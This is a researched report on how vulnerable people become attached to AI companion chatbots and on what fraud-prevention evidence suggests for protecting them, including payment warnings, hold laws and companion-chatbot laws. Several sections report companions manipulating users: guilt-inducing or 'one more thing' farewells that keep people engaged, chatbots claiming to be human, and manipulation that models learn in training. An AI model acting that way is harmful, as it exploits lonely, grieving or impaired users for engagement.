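Think Global Health quotes an anonymous romance scam victim who had accepted that "she", apparently a bot, did not really love them. "She texts me when I wake up", the victim added, and then, "My children won't even call me once a month." Learning that the love was false gave the victim nothing to replace the morning messages.

One remark cannot show how common this is, but other research on romance scams describes something similar. *Romance Scams* cites interviews in which most victims found it hard to separate the criminal from the invented partner even after learning the truth. Sorell and Whitty's *Online romance scams and victimhood* discusses victims who pay after the authorities have warned them. These victims remain attached even though they know, or at least have good reason to know, that they are dealing with a criminal.

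Most users of AI companions know from the start that they aren't talking to a person. In an opinion paper reported in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo cite several studies in which users became strongly attached to a companion they knew wasn't human. They argue that this knowledge may even strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Smith and colleagues recall a similar response to ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that mostly rephrased what users typed. Its users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it.

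A person who knows their companion is an AI and stays differs from a scam victim because there is no hidden identity to expose. If the companion harms them, the cause must be something else, such as manipulation or the loss of other relationships. They also have a stronger claim than a scam victim to decide for themselves whether to stay. A relative who thinks the relationship is a waste of time may be right, but that is a disagreement about how to live, like the ones relatives have about human partners.

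A user who knows that a companion is software may still not realise that a message such as "wait, one more thing" keeps people in the app and so earns the company money. They may also feel responsible for the companion. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire about bonds with AI, and guilt about neglecting the AI is one of the experiences it covers. De Freitas predicts that appeals to such feelings will work better on more attached users, but nobody has tested this yet.

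Some users also know that their companion is software but hold beliefs about it that most people would reject. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world or meet them in the afterlife. Telling these users that the companion is software would not contradict them. Such a belief may be only a comforting fantasy, but Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. Asking whether users know that their companion is software is therefore not enough to decide who is at risk.

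### Should anyone speak of vulnerable groups?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call some groups vulnerable, but the label can be insulting and inaccurate. *From digital companionship to capability building* points out that older people differ widely in health, education, friendships and interest in technology, and that many use digital systems to learn or create things without wanting company from them. In the Hong Kong study, some older people who were good with technology taught their peers how to avoid scams, yet a rule that treated everyone over 70 as a potential victim would include them.

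The label can also lead to blame. Sorell and Whitty note that romance scam victims often blame themselves and that others blame them too. The label may also give everyone else false confidence. A married 40-year-old engineer who thinks only lonely widows fall in love with chatbots may see less reason to watch his own habits.

Vulnerability also depends on circumstances, which change. In an AARP survey, victims of relationship scams were more likely than others to have experienced a negative life event. *Mental States*, based on 18 interviews, suggests that the scammer creates part of the vulnerability. It separates what victims bring to a scam, such as personality and experience, from the errors of judgement and strong emotions that the fraudster reinforces during it.

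*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a patient who was under stress at work, caring for someone, sleeping badly and withdrawing from other people. The patient first used a chatbot to calm down, which seemed to help, but later became seriously ill. Personality may have contributed, and one case cannot show that the chatbot caused the illness. No one could have identified this patient from a single group label, and the same person might have used the same chatbot safely a year earlier.

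In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) answers some of these objections by defining the group differently. Uğuz groups children, grieving people, isolated people and people with cognitive impairments together because they are more likely to become intensely attached to a companion, reveal intimate information or rely on it too much, even though they have no common identity. Uğuz compares their situation to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral does much more harm to some people than to others. Similarly, a companion that treats every user alike could still do most of its damage to the users least able to leave.

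Uğuz does not show that companies earn more from vulnerable users, but the comparison explains why researchers should still study users by group. They can detect unequal harm only by comparing groups. If they stopped recording whether users had dementia or were recently bereaved, the averages would look reassuring and hide the harm to those users. Some vulnerabilities also last, such as dementia, which does not go away when a person's circumstances improve, even if a good carer makes it less dangerous.

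Group comparisons are therefore useful for testing a product, but decisions about a particular person should depend on how that person is doing now, which is hard to find out. The hospice nurse's colleagues faced a version of this problem when they discussed adapting AI tools to a patient's abilities, because someone would have to decide how severe the dementia was. A companion company could look for signs of confusion or despair in its users' conversations, but a less scrupulous company could use the same signs to choose whom to manipulate.

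## Which protections for vulnerable people have reduced fraud?

The protections with the best evidence of reducing actual fraud take effect when someone makes a payment, such as a specific warning on the payment screen or a law that lets a financial firm hold the money. At that point, a bank can act on a suspicious payment without judging its customer's state of mind. Lessons about fraud can make people more careful for a few weeks or months, but there is little evidence that they prevent people from losing money.

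Most protections reduce how often scammers reach a person, help the person recognise a scam, delay the payment, or bring in someone who can intervene. The table starts with the protections that have the strongest evidence of reducing real fraud.

| Protection | How it works | Design | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning on the payment screen | Recognition and a pause | Random assignment of real customers | Fraud cases | 29% to 46% fewer over two months |
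| Power to hold payments and call a trusted contact | A pause and someone who steps in | Comparison of US states that changed their laws at different times | Suspected abuse and recorded crimes | Modest fall, larger by the fourth year |
| Training for bank staff | Someone who steps in | Trained and untrained employees | Money stopped from leaving accounts | 12 times as much per employee over six months |
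| Letters to people sending money abroad | Recognition | Follow-up without a comparison group | Payments to five countries | 72% stopped |
| Warning calls to past victims | Recognition | Random assignment | Response to a mock scam | Fewer accepted it two to four weeks later |
| Short online education | Recognition | Random assignment | Willingness to invest in a fraud | No effect after six months without a reminder |
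| Call blockers | Fewer contacts | Before and after, without a comparison group | Calls, worry and well-being | Large improvement after three months |
| Support groups for victims | Someone to talk to | No known evaluation | – | Unknown |
| Mass message from a bank | Recognition | Comparison of clients over and under 40 | Fraud cases | No detectable effect |

### Why victims click past warnings

For *Mental States*, researchers asked 17 young fraud victims in China how they had reacted to warnings from their payment platform. Nine had seen one while paying. Six victims said they skipped the warnings, four explained them away, and two asked the scammer about them. Some thought the warning was a general notice or a fault in the app. They already believed the deal was genuine, so they assumed the warning didn't apply to them.

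Once victims trust a scammer, heeding a warning means believing a stranger over someone they see as a friend. The victims in these interviews were aged 18 to 25, and their scams included fake jobs, impersonation and sham investments. Warnings would probably have even less effect in romance scams, because the scammer has months to build trust and can tell the victim in advance what the bank will say.

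People who know about a scam may not think of it in time. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, cite a Japanese police survey in which 71% of scam victims had already known the scammers' method, but 67% of victims had not considered that they might be dealing with a scam. The 71% figure alone doesn't show that such knowledge is useless. If, for example, 95% of the people who escaped also knew the method, knowing it would still offer some protection.

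Daiku and colleagues tested what stops people from using a warning. They made up a psychological effect, in which white letters on a black background make readers gullible, and told about half of their 162 participants that con artists use it. Everyone later saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Some had to read it carefully, while others had to do sums as they read.

Among the careful readers, those who had been warned about the trick rated the advertisement as more manipulative than those who hadn't, at 5.0 compared with 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Among the distracted readers, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.4, which was not a significant difference. But 96% of the warned participants later recognised the invented effect in a list of psychological terms, so most of them remembered the warning, and the distracted ones failed to apply it.

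The result fits what clinicians said about clients with brain injuries who knew the safety advice but could not use it in time. It also suggests warning people when they are about to pay, so that they don't have to remember the advice. But the result may not apply to real fraud, because an advertisement for water is not much like a scam and doing sums is different from being frightened or in love.

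### A more specific warning on the payment screen

*Mental States* tested two new fraud warnings on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform that handles more than 100 million transactions a day. When Alipay's software judged a payment risky, it showed one of three warnings at random. About 4 million users saw the existing warning, headed "Beware of Fraud", which listed several kinds of scam. Another 43,015 saw a warning that their payment was very likely a fraud and that the money would be hard to recover. The remaining 153,470 saw a warning that they might be the victim of a scam. It described particular tricks, such as asking someone to buy virtual goods, and told users to check the order on the official platform before paying.

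Over two months, fraud followed 24 in every 10,000 of the old warnings, compared with 13 and 17 in 10,000 for the two new ones. The paper prints these rates as 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17 without a percentage sign, but its statistical tests make sense only if they are percentages. The new warnings therefore reduced fraud by 46% and 29%. The paper reports improvements of 62% and 46%, which don't match these rates.

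The new warnings also put people off safe payments. Users completed a safe payment 94.6% of the time with the old warning, but only 90.4% and 90.9% of the time with the new ones. For each fraud prevented, roughly 40 to 50 users gave up a safe payment. Many could presumably pay later, so this may be an acceptable tradeoff for preventing a large loss. It would be harder to justify if the payment was someone's rent, or if people learned to ignore warnings after so many false alarms.

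This is the most convincing evidence for any of the protections because users were randomly assigned different warnings and the researchers counted real fraud. But they could count it only on Alipay, so they may have missed victims whom scammers persuaded to pay another way. They also didn't report results by age, so nobody knows whether the warnings helped older or cognitively impaired users as much as everyone else.

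### Letting financial firms hold a payment

A bank's refusal to send money for a few days is harder for a victim to overrule than a warning, which takes one tap to close. In March 2025, about half of American states allowed banks to delay payments, and more allowed brokers and investment advisers to do so, according to a count cited in Moore & Van Allen's *Newly enacted North Carolina law seeks to encourage proactive efforts*. To delay a payment, a firm must have a reasonable suspicion that someone is exploiting the customer, according to the US Department of Justice's *New Resource on State Temporary Hold Laws to Combat Elder Financial Abuse*.

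Many laws for brokers and advisers follow a 2016 model act, which also lets them call a trusted contact whom the customer has named, such as a daughter. Companionship and advice did not clearly protect the mail-fraud victims in DeLiema and colleagues' survey, but a firm can call a relative about a payment that the victim has kept secret.

States adopted the model act at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) could compare states that had adopted it with states that had not yet done so. A nationwide rise in scams would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. After adoption, financial professionals reported fewer suspected cases of elder financial abuse to the US Treasury, and FBI data showed fewer financial crimes against older people, especially high-value ones.

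The FBI data are important because the reports to the Treasury are ambiguous. An adviser who can settle a suspicion by calling the customer's daughter may no longer file a report, so reports could fall even if abuse did not. That would not explain a fall in the crimes recorded separately in the FBI data.

The size of the effect is less certain. In another version of the paper, Carlin and colleagues estimate that counties had 0.3 fewer cases a month by the second year after the law and 0.6 fewer by the fourth, or 7% and 15% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number of cases typically varies). Rice Business' *Front line against elder financial abuse* describes a 15% fall relative to the average level of abuse, which is a different measure. An early version of the paper, Carlin, Umar and Yi's *Deputization* (2020), put the fall in suspected cases at 4% to 6%.

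All the versions found that the laws helped, and two found a stronger effect where older people are more isolated. The early version also found that unmarried people, women and members of minorities benefited more. These differences make sense if the adviser does what a spouse or neighbour would otherwise do. The laws are therefore among the few protections that seem to help vulnerable people most.

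Elder financial abuse includes theft by relatives and carers. A bank's hold on a payment should work well against a nephew who is emptying his aunt's account without her knowledge. It may be less effective against a romance scam, in which the customer insists on sending the money and can try again when the hold ends. In North Carolina, the bank must release the money early if it concludes that exploitation is unlikely or if a court orders it to.

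Other countries involve the police. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is about to pay a scammer can call officers to the branch. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person objects. The order gives relatives and officers time to persuade the victim not to pay, which an on-screen prompt does not. But it also takes away an adult's control over their own money, and the police may be wrong about the scam. To judge whether the orders are worthwhile, researchers would have to measure how much money they stop and count the people who resume paying after they end.

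### Training bank staff

Permission to hold a payment helps only if someone notices that something is wrong. BankSafe, an online course by AARP, teaches bank and credit union staff to stop exploitation, not just report it afterwards. AARP piloted the course in 2018 with 1,816 employees at 82 financial institutions, and Virginia Tech compared employees who took it with a control group.

Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) reports that trained bank employees saved customers an average of $865 each over six months, compared with $70 for untrained employees. In total, the trained group stopped nearly $1 million from leaving older customers' accounts, and the untrained group stopped $54,384.

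Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer avoided losing $500,000, about half of the total saved by the trained group. Without that case, the average saving would be roughly $430 per trained employee, about six times the figure for untrained employees rather than 12 times. That is still a large difference, but with sums this uneven, a few big cases in the untrained group could have changed the result considerably.

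Trained employees also reported exploitation at four times the rate of untrained ones, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*. They probably noticed more of it, but they may also have become better at recording what they noticed. Unless employees were randomly assigned to the course, part of the gap could also come from more motivated employees or branches taking it.

Training bank staff has an advantage over training customers, because employees who have spotted one fraud can use that experience to help other customers. They also have no emotional attachment to the scammer, unlike many victims of romance fraud. But branch staff can't question someone who pays on their phone, so the benefit will shrink as people stop visiting branches.

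### Letters to people already sending money

Police can look for fraud victims in money transfer records instead of waiting for complaints. In Project Sunbird, police and consumer protection officials in Western Australia examined transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. They excluded transfers with an innocent explanation, such as business payments and money that African residents sent to relatives. Most of the remaining senders were in fake relationships with someone they had met online, according to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*.

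Officials wrote to the households of people sending money to warn of a possible scam. If the payments continued, they sent a second letter addressed to the person by name. The project had sent 4,708 letters by the end of 2015, according to WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*. In the latest evaluation, 78% of people stopped sending money in the three months after the first letter, though some later started again and 72% stopped for good. After a second letter, 62% stopped at first and 50% stopped for good.

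The evaluation did not compare the recipients with similar people who received no letter, so nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. Victims also stop when they run out of money or work out the truth on their own. The second letter went only to people who had ignored the first, so its lower success rate doesn't mean it was less persuasive.

Some of the improvement in Western Australia can't be due to the letters. The number of new senders fell by 26% in a year, from 1,074 to 795, but none of them could have received a letter before their first payment. Publicity about the project may have put some people off. *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) suggests that scammers may also have found other ways to collect money. Victims increasingly told Cross, a criminologist, that scammers had asked them to pay into Australian bank accounts, from which accomplices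 sent the money abroad. Police also heard of victims who sent prepaid cards. The project would count a victim who switched to either method as a success.

Reported losses to relationship scams in the state fell by 55%, from A$10.9 million in 2014 to A$4.9 million in 2015. But only 98 people reported such a loss in 2015, so a few very large losses could have produced much of the change. Cross supports the letters despite these doubts, and *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* (Cross, 2016) describes promising early results from Sunbird and two similar Australian projects.

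Detectives also made home visits to people who kept paying. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* reports that they planned to visit 20 people in one town who had sent a total of A$76,684 to Africa. A visiting detective can answer objections, which a letter can't, but visits are far more expensive.

Officials could easily run a randomised trial of the letters if they had more names than they could write to in a week. They could choose at random whom to contact first, then compare those people's payments with the payments of people still waiting for a letter. The police data already record payments, but would miss any that victims made by another method.

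### Warning calls to past victims

People who have already lost money to fraud are easy to identify and likely to lose more. In a study by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), AARP volunteers telephoned 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some of them about one scam, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about their television preferences.

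Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a mock version of the first scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller offered, for a $279 fee, to help the person apply for a federal grant and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice. The participants had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

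Both warnings made people less likely to accept the package without question. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked after two weeks and not after four. The warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks, but it mainly led people to accept the package while expressing doubts, and in real life a doubtful victim may still pay.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a smaller trial of such calls, an AARP Foundation study from 2003. Volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call sheets, and those who heard a warning were less likely to fall for a fake sales pitch within the next five days.

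Warning calls are one of the few kinds of fraud education that researchers have tested by trying a realistic scam on people at high risk. But the trials measured whether people accepted a package, not whether they paid, and no victim had a long relationship with the caller. Repeating the calls every few weeks might preserve the effect, although volunteers would have time to reach only a limited number of people.

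### Online lessons and how fast they fade

Online education costs much less. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 American adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same information as text, or receive nothing. The lesson described five common tactics, including false urgency and promises of enormous profits. Participants then read two fraudulent investment offers and one genuine one, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each.

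| Group | Willingness to invest in frauds, straight afterwards | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Lesson and a reminder after three months | – | 5.2 |

A single lesson had a large effect that disappeared within six months. Some people received the lesson again as a reminder, in the format they had not yet seen. Three months later, they were still more cautious than the control group, but the difference was about a quarter of the original effect.

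The lesson caused little general distrust. At first, people who had received it were slightly less willing to make the genuine investment (4.5 with the text and 4.8 with the video, compared with 5.1 without a lesson), but after six months there was no difference. In every group, people were still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the genuine offers, because scammers can promise much better returns.

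The participants who most needed help benefited least from the lesson and reminder, which made almost no difference to the third with the lowest scores on tests of numeracy, vocabulary and reasoning. In this group, people who had received only the text thought losing money on the frauds was *less* likely than similar people who had received no lesson did. This backfire needs replication, but there is no sign that written advice protected them.

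The experiment also measured only what people said they would do with money they might not have, and it is easier to say no to a written scenario on a screen than to a caller who has been friendly for weeks.

Other studies have found no improvement even in the short term. *Spot the Scam* (2026) tested how well younger and older adults could tell genuine emails from scams. Some read a list of common warning signs, others practised finding them in emails, and a control group did neither. Neither age group became better at telling the two kinds of email apart.

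Innovations for Poverty Action describes a survey in which 1,000 people in Kenya judged whether 12 messages were scams. A randomly chosen half had received tips beforehand. *Scam Identification Ability* (2023), which appears to report the same research, found that the tips made people more cautious but no better at identifying scams. Being more cautious can mean ignoring genuine messages too.

### Mass campaigns

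Banks and governments often send the same warning to everyone. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord posted a message in its online banking portal for clients over 40. The bank warned about criminals who phoned people while posing as the police or tax authorities, and told clients to hang up if a caller asked for personal information or log-in codes.

Jensen and colleagues used the age limit of 40 to test whether the message worked. They collected data on 247 fraud victims from the six months before and after the message, along with 1,200 other clients. If the message had worked, fraud should have fallen among clients over 40 compared with those under 40, and clients just over the limit should have suffered less fraud than those just under it. They found neither pattern, and the share of fraud victims rose more among clients over 40 than among younger clients after the message.

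With only 247 victims, the study could have missed a small benefit, and some clients probably never read the message. But the message was relevant to most of the victims, because it described fraud by callers who ask for log-in details, and 149 of them had given their details to such a caller. One of the bank's fraud experts pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

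Campaigns can also make fraud seem to increase by leading more people to report it, so a successful campaign could look like a failure if judged by the number of complaints. Jensen and colleagues describe a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that used radio, television, posters and 282,000 flyers. It raised awareness and reporting, but its evaluation provided little evidence about whether fraud fell.

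### Blocking calls

Call blockers stop many scammers from reaching people, so people don't have to recognise the scam. Britain's National Trading Standards gives the devices to people who receive scam calls or whose circumstances make them vulnerable. On the strictest setting, only callers on an approved list can get through.

*Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being* (Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke, 2020) compared the answers 181 people gave when they applied for a call blocker with those they gave three months after getting one. Of the 181, 81% were 65 or over. Almost all had been receiving scam or nuisance calls, but 92% received none afterwards. The share who worried about losing money fell from 77% to 17%.

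Participants' average well-being score rose from 21 to 26, which is about the national average. It rose by 5.0 points among people who called themselves vulnerable and by 3.6 among the others. Stopping scam calls helps even people who would never have paid a scammer. One disabled participant, for example, no longer had to get up to answer such calls.

However, the study had no comparison group, and people may apply for a blocker when the calls are at their worst, so the calls might soon have become less frequent anyway. Only 181 of the 770 applicants who answered the well-being questions at the start answered them again. Those who found the device useless or irritating may have been less willing to talk to the team that supplied it.

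The study also did not report whether users lost less money, although 10% had lost some in the six months before. Data from the devices show only that they block calls. *Fraudsters target over 70s with Covid scams* reports that in a later programme, whose users had an average age of 75, just over a third of 283,700 calls were scam or nuisance calls, and the blockers stopped more than 99% of those. National Trading Standards puts the savings to users and society at £20,227,167.42, which is far too precise for a figure that depends on what people would have lost without the device.

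Call blockers can also give people a false sense of security. National Trading Standards' *Successful project blocks over 100000 nuisance calls* reports that an earlier British project supplied more than 1,500 blockers, and three-quarters of those surveyed no longer felt at risk from telephone scams. They may be right about the telephone, but a blocker doesn't stop scams that arrive by letter, on the doorstep or through Facebook. It also can't protect a romance scam victim who wants to hear from the scammer and can add the number to the approved list.

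The evidence is better for a free register of people who don't want sales calls, but the register is less relevant to fraud. Signing up reduced nuisance calls by about a third in a 2014 randomised trial, according to the Scottish Government's *Effectiveness of actions to reduce harm from nuisance calls in Scotland*. The calls that stopped came from companies that obey the rules, and criminals have no reason to obey them.

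### When relatives take control

Families can block contact with scammers, or payments to them, by taking away a person's phone, internet access or bank card. The Australian clinicians interviewed for *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* said these restrictions were common but thought they often made matters worse. Someone who loses internet access may also lose most of their friends, which could make the scammer's attention even harder to give up. Some clients became angry with the relatives and friends who were trying to help.

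These are clinicians' impressions of difficult cases, and the clinicians might never have heard about a restriction that worked smoothly. They don't show that families should leave a person's savings unprotected. A limit on large transfers, for example, would protect most of the money without cutting off the person's social life. But no one seems to have tested whether narrow limits cause less resentment than broad ones.

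*In their own words* reports that only 9% of victims said they could have avoided the fraud by consulting others. Some wished they had told a friend or discussed an investment with their family before paying. Others may underestimate how much a conversation would have helped, or may remember dismissing what someone told them.

### Support after the fraud

Support groups might prevent repeat victimisation by giving people company and a place to check whether a new story is a scam. They might also reduce the shame that keeps victims from telling anyone. AARP's *Watchdog Alert Handbook* (2026) offers victims free online sessions led by peers, but it describes them as a way to begin healing emotionally, not to prevent another loss.

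Evidence that support groups for fraud victims help is limited to a few people's accounts. After a police detective put the investment fraud victims in Balcombe's study in touch with one another, a few found comfort in sharing their experience. For some, this happened only one or two years after the fraud, and scammers who hold a list of past victims can call much sooner.

People with brain injuries have even fewer options. *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* cites a survey of 101 clinicians and service providers, more than half of whom had a client affected by an online scam. They referred clients to psychologists, taught them about scams and encouraged them to join community activities, but did not consider any of these particularly effective. The researchers had also designed a safety course, CyberAbility, with people who had brain injuries, and those who helped design it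 said the work eased their shame.

Reducing victims' shame could reduce repeat fraud, because a person who isn't ashamed is more likely to tell someone about the next suspicious message. A support group with a waiting list could test this by offering places at random and recording who loses money again before those still waiting can join. Because past victims are so often defrauded again, this trial would need far fewer people than one that recruited from the general public.

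## Which protections could work for vulnerable users of AI companions?

The best-supported protections against fraud take effect when someone is about to pay. Harm from an AI companion usually builds up over months and involves little money, so there is seldom a single decisive moment to step in. The closest equivalents are when a user says goodbye, buys something in the app, or decides to do something offline because of what the companion said.

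Few laws on AI companions protect vulnerable adults at those moments. Most require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to offer help to people who mention suicide, but reserve stronger protections for children. Of the protections that might be adapted from fraud prevention, having the companion simply say goodbye when a user wants to leave has the most experimental support. Companies could do this for everyone without identifying who is vulnerable.

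### What the laws offer adults

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Protection for every user | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | AI reminders every three hours; a response to suicidal thoughts | None |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A response to suicidal thoughts; a notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | Minors |
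| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | The minors' protections, if the company doesn't determine users' ages | Minors |
| New York's second companion law | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | Minors |
| EU AI Act | Bans in force since February 2025 | A ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | People vulnerable through age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | An easy exit, an emergency contact and reminders every two hours | Minors; guidance and warnings for older people |
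| US Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Introduced in July 2026 | AI reminders; limits on guilt and pressure to stay | A ban on exploiting age-related cognitive limits |

New York passed the first American law on chatbots in its 2025 budget, and California followed later that year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the ABA Journal that the two states had taken important first steps against features that keep people online.

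By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared the 12 that legislatures had approved by June and found the same structure in all of them. Every user is told that the chatbot is an AI and gets some protection if they mention self-harm. Limits on sexual content, manipulation and some human-like behaviour apply only to minors.

Reminder requirements also vary by state. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require reminders only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

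JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors partly because a White House executive order discourages states from regulating AI but makes an exception for child safety. Its review found emotional harm among both adults and minors.

The newest laws go further, again for children. California's SB 1119 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's second law bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break it, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

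Many laws may also miss the products that older people use. Most of them exempt systems whose main purpose is something other than companionship, including virtual assistants, and California exempted smart speakers at the industry's request. JCOTS warns that such exemptions could leave out mainstream chatbots. It sees no useful policy distinction between a companion and a general chatbot that someone uses for company, since both carry the same risks. Laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska come closer to that view by covering any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation.

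Ordinary consumer protection laws can still help adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and state attorneys general have few staff to assign to chatbot cases.

### Rules for vulnerable adults in Europe, China and Congress

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly protecting vulnerable adults. It bans AI systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. This matters for AI companions because a model can learn during training to manipulate people without anyone instructing it to.

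The ban has gaps, however. A single manipulative farewell would hardly count as significant harm, although years of them might. It is also unclear whether loneliness or bereavement counts as a "social situation", since the examples in the Act's introduction, extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, are quite different.

China's rules deal with companions much more directly. The December 2025 draft would have banned companions from imitating an older user's relatives, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026). It would also have required providers to guide older users to name an emergency contact, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

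The final text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), no longer bans imitating older users' relatives. Instead, providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Dropping the ban leaves a confused person less protected against a chatbot posing as a son, but it allows a widow who understands what she is doing to talk to an imitation of her husband.

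The rules kept the emergency contact requirement in a broader form. Providers must now ask users of every age to name an emergency contact or guardian. They must get in touch with that person if the user faces a major loss of property or shows clear signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as self-harm. The rules also forbid providers from flattering users into emotional dependence or psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions.

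These protections could be hard to enforce. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is less than one per cent of Character.AI's income in its best month. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so it is unclear how they apply to someone who confides in a general assistant every night.

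The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice, is aimed at older people, but most of it would protect users of any age. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from discouraging contact with relatives, urging people to stay after they try to leave, or making them feel guilty for leaving. The bill would also forbid exploiting memory impairment, reduced executive function or limitations related to social isolation. It expressly allows chatbots that reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship". The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in July.

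Congress has little evidence to work from. The resolution that authorised the FTC's inquiry in September 2025 named the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the agency's questions don't separate them from other adults. In February 2026 Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging, asked the agency to study disabled people as well as older ones. They pointed out that disabled people may depend on carers and have few ways to get out and meet others. They also stressed older people's right to make their own decisions about AI companions.

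The FTC had not yet published its report in late June, when its chairman said lawmakers needed empirical evidence to settle debates based on anecdotes (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Scott and Kelly have also proposed the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require research on how AI affects older Americans.

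### What companies do

Companies have mostly added safeguards for children. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026 OpenAI began using signals such as the times of day when users are active to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

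Age prediction doesn't help vulnerable adults, because it only separates users under 18 from everyone else. A trusted contact could help adults too. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring letting users choose someone ChatGPT could contact in severe cases.

Social media companies have also developed protections against romance scammers. Chen and Hiniker describe a Facebook Messenger feature that warns users when a conversation with a new contact resembles a scam and suggests blocking the account. AI companion companies have less reason to add a similar warning, because they would be telling users to be wary of their own product.

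In the summer of 2026, Senators Kelly and Gillibrand asked nine AI companies how they protect older and disabled companion users, and how they track hospitalisations, financial losses and deaths involving their products (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*). At a Senate hearing, Kelly asked whether the companies know how many older adults use them (transcript in Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*). Without that number, a company can hardly tell whether its safeguards work for older people.

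### Do reminders help?

Reminding users that they are talking to software may not make them harder to influence, though lawmakers seem to assume it does. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that the evidence does not support this assumption, since users become attached to companions they know aren't human. A reminder could also hurt a lonely person by stressing that the companion listening to them is not human and can never be with them.

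The article does not include a trial of the reminders that states now require. It gives good reason to doubt that the reminders help, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Many users may dismiss them and carry on.

If the argument is right, reminding users that they are talking to an AI is most likely to hurt them when they are upset or deeply attached. Yet China's rules require providers to show this reminder in a conspicuous pop-up when a user seems overly dependent. The requirement treats dependence as if it came from a mistaken belief, but many dependent users already know they are talking to an AI.

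The case for disclosure is much stronger when the user believes the companion is human. For someone in Thongbue Wongbandue's position, preventing the chatbot from claiming to be human would probably help more than a label or pop-up, which the chatbot's own messages could contradict.

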